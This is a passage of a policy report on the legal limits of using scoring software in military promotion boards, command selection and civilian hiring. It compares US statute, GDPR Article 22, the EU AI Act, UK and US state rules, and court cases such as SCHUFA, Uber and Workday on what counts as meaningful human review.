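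An official can strike a name from a program's list as easily as from a board's. Several senior officers know whom a board chose and may notice that someone is missing, but perhaps only a few analysts would know whom a program chose. A numbered order of merit list makes interference easy to spot, however, if an independent office keeps a copy, because anyone who compares the two versions will see that number 12 is gone and number 61 has taken the place. Gelder and colleagues suggest review bodies to oversee how the services use such models, and one of these could hold the original list.

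### What candidates think is fair

People may reject a process that meets all these tests if it feels unfair. In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) found, in four laboratory experiments and a larger one inside an organisation, that people thought the same personnel decision was less fair when an algorithm made it than when a person did. They felt that an algorithm reduced them to numbers and missed the context of their work. In a 2018 Italian poll that Chiusi cites, 45 per cent said robots would never assess applicants better than a human, and only 6 per cent thought algorithms would become reliable enough to replace people.

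More recent studies found less opposition to automation. When Jabarian and Henkel let some applicants in the Philippines choose their interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI. However, those applicants knew less about the alternative than an officer knows about boards, and a human recruiter still made the decision. The result is consistent with the 2026 experiment, in which job seekers strongly preferred a process where a person made the final decision. Applicants seem fairly willing to be interviewed by a machine but much less willing to let it decide whether they are selected.

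Officers and sergeants may not react as job applicants do, because their alternative to an automated decision is a panel of their own superiors. Many Indian officers distrusted their boards, for example, and some American airmen preferred tests. A service should ask its people what they would accept before it publishes a promotion list, because those who have just missed promotion are likely to think badly of whatever process turned them down.

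## What the law requires people to decide

Congress has written selection boards into the law, so the American military services can't let a computer decide officer promotions. Sergeants and candidates for command have much less protection in statute. Civilian employers can automate more, but regulators and courts in Europe and some US states now look at what the people in an automated process actually do.

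### Why a program can't promote an officer

Sections 611 to 618 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, including *Information furnished to selection boards*, govern officer promotions from the convening of a board to the President's approval. A board must have at least five members, all senior in rank to the candidates. They swear to act "without prejudice or partiality", and nobody in authority over them may pressure them about their recommendations. For each officer the board recommends, a majority must find that the officer is fully qualified and, after every member has considered any adverse information, that the officer is among the best qualified.

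A program can't serve on a selection board because it can't hold a rank or take an oath. If a service instead had five colonels approve a program's list, they couldn't honestly sign the board's report after reading only the list. Under section 617, every member signs that report to certify that the board has carefully considered the record of each officer whose name it received.

The law doesn't specify how much reading counts as careful consideration. Most members of a Navy board vote after hearing one colleague's briefing, and the Navy treats that as enough. Congress has therefore guaranteed that people will form an opinion of every officer, but not that every board member will read the officer's file.

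Using software to screen out officers before the board meets is nearly as hard to fit into these rules as full automation. The service Secretary must give the board the names and pertinent records of all the officers it is to consider. Under section 619, that includes everyone at or past the normal point for promotion. If software removed 400 weak majors from a list of 1,000, the board would not consider 400 officers whom the law entitles to consideration.

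The law leaves more room for automation with officers who are up for early promotion. Section 619 lets a Secretary limit this group to officers found to be exceptionally well qualified, and doesn't specify how to identify them. A program could arguably do that first sort, if the Defense Department's rules allowed it. The stakes are also lower, because an officer who misses early promotion will still be considered at the normal time. Early candidates can normally fill no more than 10 percent of the promotions a board may recommend, or 15 percent with the Defense Secretary's permission.

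### What a board may see

An advisory score would leave the decision with the board, but the law also limits what a board may see. Under the U.S. Code, information about a particular officer must fall into one of four categories:

- material from the officer's official file
- other information that the Secretary finds to be substantiated, relevant and likely to matter
- whatever the officer sends to the board
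- a "factual summary" of the other three, which administrative staff prepare to help the board

If a program's score counts as "other information", the service must show it to the officer beforehand and give him a reasonable chance to comment. He has no such right if it counts as a summary. An officer with a low score would prefer the score to be treated as "other information". So might a service that wanted to find mistakes early, since an intelligence officer could point out that the program had misread his branch's reports.

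Whatever category the score falls into, all the board members must have access to it, and it becomes part of the board's record. It must also be in writing, or in a recording with a transcript. Gelder and colleagues note that only the service Secretary may address a board in person on anything other than administrative matters. A data scientist couldn't come into the room to explain why the program gave a major a low score, so the explanation would have to be on paper from the start.

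A summary that staff prepared for one board can't go to the next unless the service properly adds it to the officer's file or provides it again under the same rules. This would prevent a service from quietly carrying an old score forward from year to year.

The rules may also restrict what data can be used to train a model. Section 613a keeps a board's proceedings confidential, so a service that wanted to train a model on board members' individual scores would first have to decide whether giving those scores to its analysts was a disclosure. The list of promoted officers doesn't raise that problem, but it contains much less information than the scores.

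### How far a computer summary may go

A Defense Department instruction has allowed boards to consider "automated computer summaries" since December 2013. The previous version, from 1996, didn't mention them. Gelder and colleagues ask how much such a summary may include. Their questions can be arranged as four steps, shown here with invented examples.

| What the summary does | Example for a captain |
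| --- | --- |
| Describes the officer | Commanded a company for 18 months and got the top box in four of six reports |
| Compares him with this year's candidates | Has more top boxes than 80 per cent of them |
| Compares him with earlier candidates | Has a stronger record than most captains promoted in the past five years |
| Uses what happened to earlier officers | Has a 70 per cent chance of qualifying for command |

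The first step clearly fits the instruction, which covers summaries of information in the officer's own personnel record. The comparisons fit less clearly because they also depend on other people's records. A defender of the comparisons could answer that a rank among this year's candidates is still a fact, and that board members make the same comparison in their heads.

The last step is a forecast, and a forecast does not seem to be a "factual summary". Even if the data show that 70 per cent of similar captains qualified for command, somebody had to decide which captains were similar, and a different choice might have given 55 per cent.

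Gelder and colleagues imagine a board that receives several such forecasts, including whether a captain will complete the key assignments of a major and whether he will stay in the service for five more years. They point out that this goes well beyond how the services interpreted the rule when the paper was written, and that no service was then giving its promotion boards such metrics, but they leave open whether it would be legal. The Defense Department could rewrite its own instruction to allow forecasts, but only Congress could remove the word "factual" from the statute.

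A prediction that an officer will stay for five years might be accurate and useful for planning, but the board's job is to find the best qualified officers. A captain could lose a promotion because people with similar careers had tended to leave, even if he intended to stay.

Discrimination law limits how a service can fix a biased model. Software can adjust scores to narrow a gap between groups, but Gelder and colleagues warn that this may be legal in personnel decisions only in limited circumstances. If a program misreads intelligence officers' reports, retraining it is therefore legally simpler than adjusting its scores by race or sex.

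### The authority the Army wants

The Army said in October 2025 that it would need further authority from Congress to use its screening software on officers, but neither Task & Purpose nor MeriTalk identifies the provision that prevents this now. The most likely one is the requirement to consider every eligible officer.

Congress passed its defence act for fiscal 2026 two months later. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) lists nearly two dozen measures on AI and related technology, and none concerns selection boards. The only one listed under military personnel is a Navy pilot program that uses generative AI in training and in assessing people's proficiency. The list covers measures of interest to contractors, so it may omit a provision on selection boards. The act requires the Defense Department to create a common framework for assessing and approving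 AI models, which could apply to a promotion model if Congress allowed one.

The 2027 act doesn't look more promising. The version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that reached the full House in June has no section heading on AI in selection boards. It does have a section on the boards' composition and convening. The May text of that section, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, makes two changes, and neither involves software.

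One of them would dispense with a board, though. At present, an officer whom boards have twice passed over can stay on active duty only if another board selects him to continue. The bill would let the Secretary skip that board by recommending everyone he finds fully qualified. Officers would not compete for places, so the work would be closer to checking eligibility than to ranking, although the Secretary would decide who is fully qualified.

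Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the committee released a final text on 8 December 2026. Negotiators can add provisions at that stage, so whether the Army gets its authority this year depends on the personnel part of that text. Without that authority, the Army can use software to summarise officers' records for a promotion board, but not to decide which records the board reads.

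### Sergeants and commanders

Sections 611 to 618 don't cover enlisted promotions, which rest largely on each service's own policy. That is why the Air Force could replace its sergeants' boards with a points formula, then bring boards back for the senior grades, and why the Army could begin its pilot with sergeants. The Army's promise that people can override the software at every step is also a policy, so a later commander could change it.

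Congress occasionally sets rules for selection boards. A January 2021 law bans official photographs from the files that officer boards see and requires each service to adopt the same rule for enlisted boards. Congress could just as easily require human review for sergeants.

Selection for command isn't a promotion either, so the Army could let an algorithm choose whom to invite. An officer it passed over had no statutory right to have five senior officers consider his record. The law therefore protects an officer's chance of becoming a lieutenant colonel much better than his chance of commanding a battalion afterwards.

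In December 2024 Congress ordered a five-year pilot in which peers and subordinates assess officers eligible for command. Command boards may take the results into account. Officers have no say in who assesses them. The law lists career fields including Navy submariners, Marine infantry and Air Force logistics, and the Secretaries may add others. It lists none from the Army, which was already running such assessments and cancelled them in 2025.

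### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble mentions online recruiting without any human intervention as an example.

An employer may fully automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis at work, because few employees feel free to refuse. When an employer relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

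The first exception could cover some early screening. Guidelines from European data protection authorities give the example of a popular employer that gets tens of thousands of applications for one post. It may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones, because nobody could read them all. An army with 1,900 files would have trouble making the same argument, because a dozen colonels could read them.

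An employer can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but the same guidelines require that person's review to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under the rule if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a low score for a woman who wanted a loan, and the bank turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. If the court had agreed, nobody would have had to answer for the score, since the bank couldn't explain it and the agency hadn't refused the loan.

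In that case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The same reasoning would apply to a company whose recruiters reject nearly everyone a supplier's program marks as weak. It is less clear whether it would apply if recruiters departed from the program in, say, 15 per cent of cases. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that recruiters are deferring to the program, because they may have read the files and reached the same view. An employer could show which is happening by having recruiters score the files before they see the program's results.

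Article 22 also protects each person separately, so a candidate whose file nobody opened has had a fully automated decision, even if reviewers checked a random sample of other people's files. This affects how an organisation can divide its reviewers' time. Reading only the files near the cut line may correct the most mistakes per hour, but it leaves candidates far below the line with fully automated decisions.

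### The Uber drivers

In April 2023, in a case that drivers brought against Uber, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what the company's reviewers had done. Uber's software had flagged the drivers for suspected fraud, and the company had shut them out of its app, in effect dismissing them. Uber said that members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases before it acted, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

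The appeal court disagreed and found that Uber hadn't shown the review to be much more than symbolic, partly because the company hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had. Uber therefore had to give the drivers information about how it had made the decisions.

The ruling puts the burden of proof on the employer. A policy requiring people to review every case isn't enough if the employer can't show who the reviewers were and what they did. Few organisations routinely keep such evidence. It would help to log which documents each reviewer opened, how long they spent on them and what the result was, though the log would also show that some reviewers spend little time.

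It isn't clear how far these rules protect soldiers. The GDPR doesn't apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security. Promoting a major might fall under that exclusion, but hiring a civilian accountant for a defense ministry probably wouldn't.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person.

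The definition is close to the European one, but a British employer no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions. It can reject applicants without human review if it tells them about the decision and lets them comment, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. In most cases, human review is therefore no longer a condition of the decision. Candidates have to request it, and they are unlikely to do so if they never learn that their rejection was a mistake.

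The old restrictions still largely apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A promotion program that used medical fitness grades could be subject to them. British law also allows exemptions where national security or defence requires them, so a soldier may not have the same rights as a civil servant.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system as well as the individual decision. It classes software for recruitment, promotion and dismissal as high-risk. Software that does only a narrow procedural task, which might include checking that candidates have attended a required course, can be exempt from this classification unless it profiles people.

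The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its results, overriding it and stopping it. The Act also explicitly requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias. The employer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell workers and their representatives about the system before using it at work.

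The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for employment systems. Employers should check the amended timetable before relying on either date.

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army that built its own program for scoring majors would probably be exempt. The exemption is less clear if the army bought the same personnel software as a bank, because the supplier also sells that product for civilian use and would have to make it meet the Act's requirements.

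### American employers

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and the state rules don't apply to military promotions. California has two sets of rules. Its civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring and promotion systems. They also cover software that only helps a person decide, so an employer can't avoid them by adding a human reviewer. Employers must keep these systems' data for four years.

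California's privacy regulations do depend on the reviewer. From 1 January 2027, businesses they cover must give people notice, information and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in matters such as hiring and promotion. Technology doesn't count as replacing a person who

- knows how to interpret its output,
- analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and
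- has the authority to change the decision.

This definition is the most practical in any of these laws because an employer can check each part of it. A recruiter who sees only a score and an "accept" button does not meet the second part.

By contrast, Colorado's 2024 law, as passed, covers any AI system that is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, even if a person makes the final choice. Anyone harmed by the decision must get the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where that is technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes, so employers need to work from the current version rather than the 2024 text.

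The most important American court case concerns a software supplier, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, and the company answered that its customers make the hiring decisions.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. Under that theory, if employers had delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday, it could be liable for how it rejected them. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

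The agency argument has something in common with SCHUFA, since in both cases a supplier said that someone else had made the decision. But the argument would be of little use to a soldier, because American courts have generally held that federal employment discrimination laws don't cover uniformed members of the military.

### What counts as a person deciding

| Law | What people must do |
| --- | --- |
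| US officer promotions | A majority of at least five officers must judge each officer they recommend, and the board must consider every record |
| GDPR | Someone able to change the result must really consider the case, and not simply follow a score |
| UK Act of 2025 | Take a meaningful part in the decision, or be available if the candidate asks |
| EU AI Act | Trained people with authority must be able to understand, override and stop the system |
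| California privacy rules | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision |
| Colorado's 2024 text | Hear an appeal where feasible; having a person decide doesn't exempt the employer |

These tests would give different results for the same review. Suppose a company copied the Army's 2023 procedure. A program would rank 1,800 managers overnight, and senior staff would take four hours the next morning to suggest changes, which allows eight seconds for each manager.

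Under the GDPR, the company would struggle to show that anyone had considered most of the managers individually. It would also fail California's test, since nobody can analyse a score and a file in eight seconds. In Britain the decisions would probably count as solely automated, but the company could still make them if it offered the required safeguards. The AI Act's oversight duty might be easier to meet, because it concerns what the overseers are able to do and doesn't require them to read every file.

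The US Army would break the law if it used this procedure to promote majors, but no statute on promotion boards prohibited what it did, which was to use the procedure to invite officers to compete for command.

A reviewer could pass most of these tests and still make the selections worse. The AI Act comes closest to addressing this, but its requirement on automation bias covers only reviewers who trust the machine too much.
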